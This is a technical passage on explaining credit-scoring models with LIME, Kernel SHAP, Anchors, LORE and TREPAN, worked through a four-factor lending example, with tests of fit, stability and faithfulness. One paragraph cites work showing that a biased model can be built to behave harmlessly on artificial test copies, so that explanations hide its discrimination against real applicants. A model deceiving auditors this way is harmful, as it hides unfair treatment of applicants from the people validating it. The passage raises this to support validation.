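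Using more copies reduces the random variation between runs but requires more queries to the model. For credit data, the extra queries usually take little time. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are only 16 possible copies, so a lender can run them all and have no sampling noise.

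### Querying the model

The model's output for each copy becomes the target of the regression. The package expects probabilities from a classifier, but a lender can supply log-odds instead. Suppose an applicant to the four-factor lender with no adverse factors has a 1% chance of default. Then removing a delinquency from an applicant with all four factors lowers the chance of default by 12 percentage points, from 99% to 87%. Removing it from an applicant whose only other factor is many inquiries lowers the chance by 60 points, from 71% to 11%. In log-odds, the fall is 3 in both cases.

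A linear surrogate assumes that effects add up, so log-odds are a suitable target when the model adds its effects on that scale. Probabilities are easier to explain to an applicant, but a linear surrogate may fit them worse. The surrogate can also be fitted to the decision itself, coded as one for a refusal and zero for an approval. This ties the explanation directly to the outcome but discards information about how far the applicant was from the cut-off.

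### Weighting the copies by closeness

After recoding, the squared distance between a copy and the applicant is the number of features on which they differ. This measure is crude because an applicant with utilisation of 63% and a copy with 61% count as different if a bin edge lies between them, while 63% and 99% may count as the same.

The kernel width has no natural value. The package's documented default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, which is 1.5 for four inputs and 7.5 for a hundred. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this is too wide to be truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory, because very small widths push all the weights towards zero and at moderate widths the sign of a weight can change. Both views can be right, because the default gives steadier results partly by treating distant copies almost like near ones.

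A narrow kernel has the opposite problem. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives an example with 20 features and a width of 0.25, the package's default for images. A copy that differs from the case on half its features gets a closeness weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The chance that a random copy differs on at most one feature is about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 5,000 copies would usually include none, leaving the regression with almost nothing to learn from.

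*OptiLIME* (2020), which Visani co-wrote, describes the choice of kernel width as a trade-off. In its example, a wider kernel made the explanation more stable but worsened the linear model's fit. In *S-LIME*, however, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that a very narrow kernel could also fit badly when they explained a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, every weight was zero. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

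LIME works poorly with a large number of inputs at any kernel width, because the random copies all lie at a similar, large distance from the case. Visani applied LIME to a gradient-boosted credit model that had 100 inputs and predicted well, but the explanation gave nearly all the inputs similar, low weights. Visani advises reducing the number of inputs before building the model, which does not help a validator who has to explain a model already in use.

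### Fitting and reading the linear model

Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K features with lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, then refit the weights on those features by ordinary least squares. The package keeps up to ten features by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds features to the surrogate one at a time. Otherwise it fits all of them and keeps those with the largest weights. Adding features one at a time is slow when there are many, and fitting them all at once can give unstable weights if they overlap. A short list is easier to read but leaves out part of what the surrogate could have described.

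The package also uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg find that this makes almost no difference with 5,000 copies and the default width. But with a narrow kernel, the closeness weights are so small that the penalty dominates and shrinks the explanation towards zero. Visani recommends dropping the penalty. Ridge regression is useful for noisy data, but a black-box model's outputs contain no noise, since the same copy always gets the same output.

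Each remaining weight is the change in the surrogate's output when a copy has the applicant's value for that feature instead of another value. A positive weight on a default score means the feature counts against the applicant. The weight depends on the replacement values LIME used, so the weight for "utilisation above 62%" is relative to the other utilisation bins, not to zero utilisation.

The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the case and R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A low R² is a warning that no linear model fits well at that width. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. A high R² shows only that the surrogate matches the model closely on the copies LIME generated.

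### An applicant with all four adverse factors

Suppose an applicant to the four-factor lender has a short history, high utilisation, a delinquency and many inquiries. LIME makes copies of this applicant, keeping each factor or replacing it with its harmless value with equal chance. The surrogate predicts the log-odds and includes a constant, with no penalty or limit on the number of features.

Every factor that a copy replaces multiplies its closeness weight by exp(−1/σ²). Tan and colleagues show that this has the same effect as giving all copies equal weight but keeping each factor with probability

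q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

Delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds whatever other factors a copy has, so its weight is 3. Inquiries get a weight of 2.5 for the same reason. Short history adds 4 only in copies that keep high utilisation. These copies are a share q of the total, so the average effect of short history is 4q, and the regression gives it that weight. High utilisation also gets a weight of 4q.

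| | Width 1.5 | Width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Short credit history | 2.44 | 3.93 |
| High card utilisation | 2.44 | 3.93 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two main reasons for the refusal are delinquency and inquiries at a width of 1.5, but short history and high utilisation at 0.5. Only the width has changed; the model, the applicant and the copies are the same. The interacting factors, short history and high utilisation, overtake inquiries when the width falls below about 1.40, and delinquency when it falls below about 0.95. The default of 1.5 is close to the first threshold.

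Both sets of weights are correct, but they describe different comparisons. At 0.5, about 93% of the total weight falls on exact copies of the applicant, and nearly all the rest on copies with one factor replaced. The surrogate therefore describes the effect of changing one factor while the other three stay the same. At 1.5, about half the weight falls on copies that lack at least two of the factors, so the surrogate describes an average over applicants who share only some of this applicant's problems. LIME's formula provides no basis for choosing between them. A lender that has to name the principal reasons needs to decide which comparison it means before it sees the weights.

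Different software settings would change the numbers again. Garreau and von Luxburg report that the package divides the squared distance by 2σ² instead of σ². The package would also draw yes-or-no factors according to their frequency, so 40% of copies would have high utilisation and 30% would have a short history. The reversal remains with both changes. Short history gets 1.82 and high utilisation 1.39 at a width of 1.5, and 3.33 and 3.04 at 0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg also give the default width as √(0.75d) for d inputs, which is 1.73 here and differs from the documentation. A validator should therefore record the actual width and kernel formula, since "default settings" is ambiguous.

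Using the decision as the target would hide the difference between the factors. Removing any one factor still leaves a pair that is enough for a refusal, so all four get the same weight. That weight is 0.38 at a width of 1.5 and 0.04 at a width of 0.5. Someone reading the explanation at the smaller width might conclude that none of the four mattered.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP calculates Shapley attributions with the same kind of regression. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, drop the penalty and replace the exponential kernel with

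π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where M is the number of features, k is the number that the copy keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. For the four-factor applicant, the weights of a single copy are:

| Factors replaced | LIME, width 1.5 | LIME, width 0.5 | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.0003 | 0.125 |
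| 3 | 0.26 | 0.000006 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.0000001 | Infinite |

The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly for the applicant and the reference case. LIME has no such constraint, and at a width of 1.5 its surrogate predicts 8.89 for this applicant, while the model outputs 9.5. Kernel SHAP gives the Shapley attributions from the first section, which add up to 9.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine this exact match with two other properties. The first is that a feature absent from the case gets zero attribution. The second is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or rises in every combination of features. LIME's kernel is a rule of thumb that does not guarantee all three properties. Lundberg and Lee had already found in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting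 model predictions* (2016) that the choice of kernel strongly affects how a regression divides non-linear effects among the features.

Kernel SHAP removes the need to choose a width by giving up LIME's idea of closeness. A copy that keeps only one of the applicant's factors counts as much as one that keeps three. The user still has to choose the reference values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the result is only as sound as the method for filling in missing inputs. Thirty inputs give more than a billion possible copies, so in practice the software samples a small fraction of them and the attributions are estimates.

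### Anchors and LORE

Two other methods give a rule instead of weights. Anchors, which the three inventors of LIME published in 2018, looks for a short condition that fixes the model's decision almost regardless of the other inputs. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) describe it as a search for the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold. Precision is the share of altered copies satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant, and coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies. The search uses a bandit algorithm, which queries the model more often about the candidate rules that look most promising.

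Suppose the four-factor lender sets the precision threshold at 95% and draws copies at the frequencies in its applicant population. No single factor meets the threshold, since even short histories lead to a decline only 43% of the time. "Short history and high utilisation" has a precision of 100% and covers 12% of applicants. "Delinquency and many inquiries" is equally precise but covers 5%, so Anchors would return the first rule. That rule is true, but an applicant who paid down the card in response would be refused again because of the delinquency and inquiries.

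LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), introduced by Guidotti and colleagues, also identifies what would have to change to reverse the decision. It uses a genetic algorithm to create artificial applicants similar to the real one, repeatedly mutating and recombining them and keeping the fittest. Half of the final set get the same decision as the real applicant, and half get the opposite decision. LORE then fits a decision tree to this set. The real applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule, and the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules.

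Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a 22-year-old who has no job and no car and asks for a loan of 10,000. Under the rule, the model refuses unemployed applicants aged 25 or under who ask for more than 5,000. One counterfactual is to be over 25 and ask for no more than 5,000, and another is to have a job as a clerk and own a car. For the applicant with all four adverse factors, a tree that reproduced the model would give four counterfactuals, each changing one factor from each pair, such as lowering utilisation and clearing the delinquency. Neither set of LIME weights shows that this applicant needs two changes.

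*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), by LORE's developers, argues that rules like these are easier to follow than LIME's weights. However, the rules still depend on arbitrary settings. Guidotti and colleagues call LORE parameter-free because the user does not have to choose a number of features or a level of precision, but the algorithm fixes the number of generations and the rates of mutation and recombination. Visani adds that LORE does not define how far its neighbourhood extends, so the user cannot tell how large a change the rules cover. The counterfactuals also describe the tree, not the black-box model, so a lender should run the changed application through the model before telling an applicant that two changes would lead to approval.

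## Testing whether a local explanation can be relied on

At kernel widths of 1.5 and 0.5, LIME gave different main reasons for refusing the applicant with all four adverse factors. Before relying on either explanation, a lender needs to know whether the surrogate matches the model near the applicant (local fit), whether the explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed (stability), and whether it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on (faithfulness). An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

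### Local fit

Local fit is fidelity measured on cases close to the applicant. The usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ[f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ[f(z) − f̄]²

f(z) and g(z) are the outputs of the model and the surrogate for an altered copy z, and f̄ is the model's average output over all the copies. LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the model on every copy, 0 if it does only as well as always predicting f̄, and negative if it does worse.

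Some researchers instead report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the surrogate's output and the model's. It has the same units as the model's output, so an RMSE of 0.10 on a probability means the surrogate typically differs from the model by about 10 percentage points.

Both explanations of the four-factor applicant fit well on their own copies, with an R² of 0.88 at a width of 1.5 and 0.99 at 0.5. The scores change if each surrogate has to predict the model's log-odds in the other's neighbourhood:

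| | Tested at width 1.5 | Tested at width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted at width 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Surrogate fitted at width 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

An R² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the neighbourhood. A validator comparing two explanations should test both on the same copies.

Linear surrogates often fit much worse than this. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained neural networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets, none of them about credit, and explained them with standard LIME. The average R² ranged from 0.24 for handwritten digits to 0.89 for diabetes records. For California house prices it was 0.30, so the linear surrogates did not account for about 70% of the variation in the network's outputs.

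Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested progressively deeper networks and report that the R² of linear surrogates often fell below 0.2 once a network had three or more hidden layers. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which LIME scored 0.89 and 0.87 on two of the data sets for networks with four hidden layers. Greater complexity tends to reduce the fit, but a validator can't predict the fit from the number of layers and has to measure it.

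On the credit data that Shrestha and colleagues used, LIME's RMSE at the default kernel width was 0.41 for a naive Bayes classifier, 0.32 for a random forest and 0.65 for a neural network. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have done better on the neural network, because the models' outputs were probabilities and its RMSE could not have exceeded 0.5. LIME's error was this high partly because the test points came from a ball around each applicant, while LIME had trained on points from a much wider area.

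At a width of 0.1, the errors on the credit data fell to between 0.03 and 0.09. Part of this drop may not reflect a better surrogate, because a model's output usually varies less in a smaller neighbourhood, where even a constant would have a small error. R² corrects for this by comparing the surrogate's error with that of a constant.

Tree-based models are an extreme case, since their output consists of flat steps. Gaudel and colleagues point out that a sufficiently local linear explanation of a random forest has weights of zero. The surrogate then has no error but is useless as an explanation.

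A more flexible surrogate often fits better. For the house prices, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos got an R² of 0.89 with a decision tree and 0.96 with a neural decision tree, which has gradual splits instead of abrupt ones. But the ordinary tree scored only 0.56 on the diabetes records, well below the linear surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues used a surrogate whose slopes can change at thresholds and that can include interactions. Combined with copies drawn close to the case, it reduced LIME's error by 65% on average. They consider it about as readable as a linear model, but readers have to follow thresholds and interactions instead of one weight per input.

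A good fit shows only that the surrogate matches the model on the copies in the test, and many of those may be unrealistic. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an adversary can exploit such copies to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. The model would discriminate against real applicants but apply a harmless rule to artificial ones, so a surrogate could fit the artificial copies perfectly and reveal nothing about the discrimination. Testing the surrogate on real records similar to the applicant's would help, if there were enough of them.

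### Repeated runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs for the same applicant can give different weights. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure this by running LIME several times and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair of explanations:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of input i in the two runs. The stability score is the average over all pairs, and it equals 1 if the weights have the same proportions in every run. Standard LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight data sets.

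A high cosine similarity does not guarantee that two explanations give the same principal reasons. The two explanations of the four-factor applicant have a cosine similarity of 0.97, although their top two reasons are completely different. Cosine similarity compares all the weights, while a lender that has to state the principal reasons cares most about the order of the weights.

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two stability indices, one for the choice of features and one for the size of their weights. Both run from 0 to 100%.

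The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether repeated runs select the same features:

VSI = average over all pairs of runs of (features that both runs selected) / p

where p is the number of features in each explanation. Suppose that two runs select delinquency and inquiries, and a third selects delinquency and short history. The three pairs of runs share two, one and one of their two features, so the VSI is (100% + 50% + 50%) / 3, or 67%. That is a poor result, because choosing two of the four factors at random would give 50% on average.

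The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. For every run that selects a feature, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the weight w:

w ± 1.96 · √Var(w)

It then finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, and averages this share over the features.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a sample of 56,311 loan records from several Italian lenders, 3% of them from bad payers. They explained a gradient-boosted model's output for one good payer, running LIME ten times and keeping seven features each time. With a kernel width of 3 and a ridge penalty of 1, the VSI was 89% and the CSI 93%. With a width of 1.3 and a penalty of 0.001, the VSI fell to 14% and the CSI to 57%. Because both settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the instability. The test took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so lenders don't need to rely on a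 single run to save time.

The CSI can be high even when the weights are imprecise, because wide intervals overlap easily. A validator should look at the width of the intervals as well as the score.

Neither index shows whether the explanation is right. Visani and colleagues warn that a stable explanation may still fit the model poorly. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments on house prices, standard LIME had a stability score of 0.999 but an R² of only 0.30. DLIME, which uses real records instead of random copies, scored a perfect 1.000 for stability and 0.26 for fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the near-perfect stability of linear surrogates partly to their inflexibility. *OptiLIME* uses the VSI, the CSI and R² together to choose a kernel width, to avoid choosing one that gives a stable but badly fitting explanation.

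Repeated runs also use the same settings, so they can't reveal whether other settings would change the explanation. If a lender ran LIME on all 16 possible copies of the four-factor applicant, both indices would be 100% at either width, but the two widths would give different principal reasons. To detect that, the lender has to repeat the test with other reasonable settings.

### Similar applicants and retrained models

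Another kind of stability concerns nearly identical applicants. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, they proposed measures of this stability and found that common methods scored poorly.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure what they call regularity, the average cosine similarity between a case's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. With two neighbours, standard LIME scored from 0.65 on the digits to 0.98 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. All eight scores were below the corresponding scores for repeated runs. Explanations that hardly varied between runs could still differ considerably between similar cases.

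A low score may reflect the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the explanation. Suppose two applicants to the four-factor lender both have short credit histories and are identical except that one has high card utilisation. Correcting the credit history would lower the log-odds by 4 for the applicant with high utilisation and leave the other's unchanged, so a faithful explanation has to differ between them. Conversely, LIME's default bins can hide a real difference in how the model treats two similar applicants. A validator who finds an abrupt change in the explanation should query the model for both applicants to see whether its behaviour changes too.

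Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. This is a particular concern in credit because few borrowers default. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, found that LIME and SHAP explanations of random forests and boosted trees became less stable as defaults became rarer.

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this work to models that account for the cost of each mistake. They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs 75% of the loan, so missed defaults count for more on larger loans. They took four public credit data sets and varied the share of defaulters in the training data from 1% to 30%, keeping the sample size the same. At each rate they drew 25 samples, trained a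 new model on each and compared the models' feature importances. The cost-sensitive models saved money but had significantly less stable explanations than ordinary ones, especially when defaults were rare.

The rarity of defaults probably has this effect partly because a sample of 1,000 borrowers with a 1% default rate contains only ten defaulters, so exchanging a few of them can change the model. The explanations may then change because they faithfully reflect a different model. The experiment by Ballegeer and colleagues does not separate such changes from instability in the explanation method, but it is still relevant to a lender that retrains regularly and doesn't want its stated reasons to shift each time.

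Stability also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) tested LIME explanations on the German Credit data, a small public data set that researchers often use, and found a stability index of 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across boosted models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle changed more. If this holds elsewhere, the first reason in a list will be more dependable than the third or fourth.

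### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Faithfulness tests change the applicant's inputs and compare the effect on the model's output with what the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues use three well-known measures to show how much such tests can differ. Infidelity, which they take from Yeh and colleagues, tests a set of attributions φ:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

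Here s is the model's score and I is a random change to the applicant's inputs. The predicted fall in the score is φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its input. The expression in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means the predicted and actual falls matched exactly for every change.

For the four-factor applicant, each change replaces some of the adverse factors with harmless values. The predicted fall is the sum of their attributions. Suppose a test replaces only high utilisation. The score falls by 4, from 9.5 to 5.5. The Shapley attribution of 2 is wrong by 2, so the squared error is 4. The table gives the average squared error for three ways of choosing the changes:

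| Explanation | One factor at a time | Random combinations | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, width 0.5 | 0.003 | 3.72 | 14.87 |
| LIME, width 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Shapley attributions | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

In the middle column, each factor has a 50% chance of being replaced. All three explanations are exact for delinquency and inquiries, so every error comes from the interaction between short history and high utilisation. A different explanation performs best in each column. At a width of 0.5, LIME was fitted mostly to single changes, while Shapley attributions have to match the full change. A test can therefore favour an explanation just because it measures what that explanation's method was designed to capture.

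Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a list of features without weights. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them in 2020 for text classifiers, where the list consists of words. For a list R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the listed features alone are enough to produce nearly the same output. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the output falls a long way without them. DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class as the score. The table below uses the log-odds added by the adverse factors, which puts the lists in the same order:

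| Two stated reasons | Score with only these | Sufficiency | Score without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Short history and delinquency | 3.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

The pair that ranks highest on sufficiency is delinquency and inquiries, while the pair that ranks highest on comprehensiveness is short history and delinquency. The lender refuses applicants who score over its cut-off of 3.5. An applicant with only a delinquency and many inquiries would be over the cut-off and refused. But if the four-factor applicant corrected both, the score would still be 4.0 and the lender would refuse again. Correcting short history and delinquency would reduce the score to 2.5 and lead to approval, although those two factors alone would not have caused a refusal.

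These measures also depend on the values that replace the removed features. If the altered record is unrealistic, a bad score may reflect the model's erratic behaviour instead of a fault in the explanation.

### What theory can guarantee

Mathematical results can show when an explanation must be right and when it may fail. The most reassuring result for LIME is Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that it recovers the coefficients of a linear model. According to Gaudel and colleagues, it recovers them only up to a scaling that depends on the case, the kernel width and how LIME generates copies.

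A lender can check LIME by running it on an old scorecard whose points it already knows. Gaudel and colleagues describe a similar test for models whose important features are known. It measures recall, the share of those features that the explanation includes, and precision, the share of the explanation's features that are in the known set. A failure on the scorecard would reveal a bad setting, such as a number of bins that hides an important input, although a success would not prove that LIME works on a boosted model.

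Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2024 that attributions for complex models often fail as tests of a model's properties in general settings. For example, the equal Shapley attributions of short history and high utilisation do not show whether correcting one factor would lower the score.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, go further and ask when a local explanation reveals anything substantial about a model. They imagine someone who knows only that the model belongs to a certain family, such as decision trees. Learning the model's output for one applicant rules out every member of the family that would give a different output. The explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call it informative if

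Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

F_predict is the set of models that give the same output for that applicant. F_explain is the smaller set of models that also give the same explanation. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which roughly measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels. An informative explanation must leave a simpler set of possible models, so ruling out a few models is not enough.

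By this definition, Shapley attributions and anchors are not informative about decision trees in general. Counterfactual explanations and gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, are not informative about differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation of a gradient, and they say many of their negative results apply to any explanation that can be derived from the gradient.

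These explanations become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. For Shapley attributions and anchors, a shallow decision tree is enough. For gradients, the model's slopes and curvature must be low. Another solution is to state a region in which the explanation holds, instead of giving it for a single point.

The four-factor model shows why. For an applicant with only a delinquency and many inquiries, LIME's explanation gives no weight to credit history or utilisation. LIME could give the same explanation for a model that never used either factor. The applicant would learn something true about the refusal but could not tell which of the two models made the decision.

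Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. They find it hard to imagine that such explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Their conclusion applies most strongly to an applicant who sees one explanation and can't query the model. A validator can recover some of the missing information by examining the model's structure and testing as many cases as necessary. An explanation can also answer an applicant's question about one refusal without being informative about the model as a whole. But the result does mean that no one can infer the behaviour of an arbitrarily complex model from a single explanation, however faithful.

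### Disagreement between explanation methods

A lender that compares several methods to gain confidence in an explanation may find that they disagree. The usual name for this difficulty, the disagreement problem, comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna and colleagues, which Günther and colleagues cite as evidence that different methods tend to produce widely different results.

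*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on the German Credit data, three versions of SHAP identified the same ten most important features, but LIME shared only six of them. Even between two versions of SHAP, only seven features had the same rank.

Agreement between methods that share a design is weak evidence that their explanations are reliable. The three versions of SHAP all estimate Shapley values, so they are likely to select similar features and could share the same faults. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. For the four-factor applicant, LIME at a width of 0.5 ranks short history and high utilisation first, while Shapley attributions rank them last. Neither calculation has sampling error. The rankings differ because the two methods measure different things, and averaging their results would not give a valid measure of either.

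### Disagreement between measures

Faithfulness measures disagree too, so choosing the explanation that scores best can give different results depending on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there is a model and a case for which the two measures rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. The four-factor applicant is such a case for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

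Measures of stability can also conflict. On the German Credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* found LIME less stable than SHAP, while *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found LIME the most stable of the methods it compared. The two papers defined stability differently, so a lender could cite either result.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that every faithfulness measure they examined contains three choices. They write this in a general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

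Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω drawn from ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

In this formula, e is the explanation, x the applicant and s the model's score. The comparison rule ν determines which altered cases ω to compare with the applicant. The assessment rule ℓ determines what counts as a good response from the model in each comparison. The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them. Higher values are better, so a measure such as infidelity needs a minus sign.

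They rewrite eight existing measures this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five are enough to show the differences:

| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the inputs | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change in score (smaller is better) | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all sets the same size | The actual change in score, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
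| Comprehensiveness | Stated features removed | Fall in score (larger is better) | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only stated features kept | Fall in score (smaller is better) | Average |
| PGU | Random changes to features outside the top-ranked set | Size of the change in score (smaller is better) | Average |

A small change to one of these choices can reverse the result. Faithfulness correlation measures whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the score. For the four-factor applicant's Shapley attributions, it is −0.75 when the test replaces one factor at a time, which means larger attributions tend to go with smaller changes. It is +0.45, a moderately good result, when the test replaces two factors at a time.

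The test result also depends on how the errors are combined. When the test replaces one factor at a time, the Shapley attributions have an average squared error of 2, but the squared error is 0 for delinquency and inquiries and 4 for each of the other two factors. A lender worried about giving any applicant a seriously wrong reason might prefer to use the largest error.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement arises mainly because a list of features does not specify what it claims about the model's behaviour. They consider this more important than rival ideas of faithfulness or different amounts of error in estimating the same quantity. The measures all require an explanation's claim to be accurate, but "delinquency and inquiries" could mean that these factors were enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness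 the second.

On this view, the purpose of the explanation has to justify each choice, and it is a mistake to look for one correct measure. Shanklin and colleagues consider three kinds of reasons: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the applicable rules require it to disclose, and what the disclosure is meant to achieve. They apply this approach to adverse action notices and find that the purpose supports some choices but does not settle others.

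Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote one earlier study that considered some faithfulness measures too unreliable for real use, and another that doubted whether faithfulness was a sensible goal for certain neural networks. Other studies evaluate the measures themselves, for example by checking how often they score a faithful explanation higher than a random one. Shanklin and colleagues reply that even a perfectly reliable measure can test the wrong claim.

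Their argument covers attributions and lists of features, but not tests that retrain the model after removing a feature. They also do not specify who should make the choices. A lender that could pick its measure after seeing the results could defend any of the three explanations in the infidelity table. A validator can prevent this by fixing the test in advance. For example, the validator could decide to replace one factor at a time with an agreed reference value and report the largest gap between the predicted and actual change. If the explanation fails, the lender would have to improve it or justify a different test by the explanation's purpose.

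## Extracting rules that describe the whole model

A validator could check thousands of local explanations without learning which combinations of inputs generally lead a model to decline applicants. Global rule extraction aims to find those combinations, either by querying the model and generalising from its outputs or by working out the rules from its weights or trees. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the traditional names, "pedagogical" for the first approach and "decompositional" for the second. Querying also works on a model that a lender has bought and can't open.

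### Two derivations of the same rules

The four-factor lender is small enough to try both routes by hand. With four yes-or-no factors, there are 16 possible applicants. Querying the model about each of them gives seven refusals and nine approvals. Four of the refusals are the applicants with short history and high utilisation, whatever their other two factors, so those other factors can be dropped. The same reasoning applies to the four applicants with a delinquency and many inquiries. One applicant belongs to both groups, which is why there are seven refusals and not eight. The result is two rules:

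- Decline if history is short and utilisation is high.
- Decline if there is a delinquency and many inquiries.

Someone who could read the model's internal structure would start from its formula instead:

score = 4h + 3d + 2.5i

Here h is 1 if history is short and utilisation is high, d is 1 if there is a delinquency, and i is 1 if there are many inquiries. Each is 0 otherwise. If h is 1, the score is at least 4, which exceeds the cut-off of 3.5. If h is 0, the score exceeds the cut-off only when d and i are both 1. This gives the same two rules without any queries.

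The rules reproduce every decision, but they reduce the formula's eight possible scores, from 0 to 9.5, to two outcomes. The rules also apply to only one cut-off. If the lender lowered it to 2.75, a delinquency alone would be enough for a refusal. If the lender raised it to 4.5, short history and high utilisation would no longer be enough without a delinquency or many inquiries. A lender that changes its cut-off therefore has to extract the rules again, even though the model is the same.

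### TREPAN

A real credit model has too many possible input combinations to query them all, so a querying method has to choose which ones to try. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik designed for neural networks, chooses them while it grows a decision tree:

1. It replaces the real outcomes in the training data with the network's own classifications.
2. At each node, it counts the training cases that reach that point in the tree. If there are too few, it makes up more, drawing each input at random from its distribution in the training data but keeping to the conditions on the path to the node. It then asks the network to classify them.
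3. It finds the best single condition for splitting these cases, then tries to improve it by adding others.
4. It expands the node where a further split could gain the most fidelity.
5. It stops splitting a node when nearly all the cases there get the same classification, and stops growing the tree when it reaches a size limit.

Each split in a decision tree divides the data, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the lowest splits from very few examples. In a file of 1,000 applicants to the four-factor lender, only about 50 would have both a delinquency and many inquiries. TREPAN can create as many more artificial applicants of this kind as it needs and query the network about them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real or artificial, before every split.

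A split in TREPAN can be an m-of-n test, which is true if at least m of its n conditions are true. For example, "2 of {short history, high utilisation, delinquency}" is true for anyone with at least two of the three. TREPAN builds these tests greedily, at each step adding one condition and either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It compares candidates by gain ratio, which measures how well a split separates the classes, adjusted for how finely it divides the cases.

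To decide which node n to expand next, TREPAN calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those cases. The product is the share of all cases that the tree currently gets wrong at that node.

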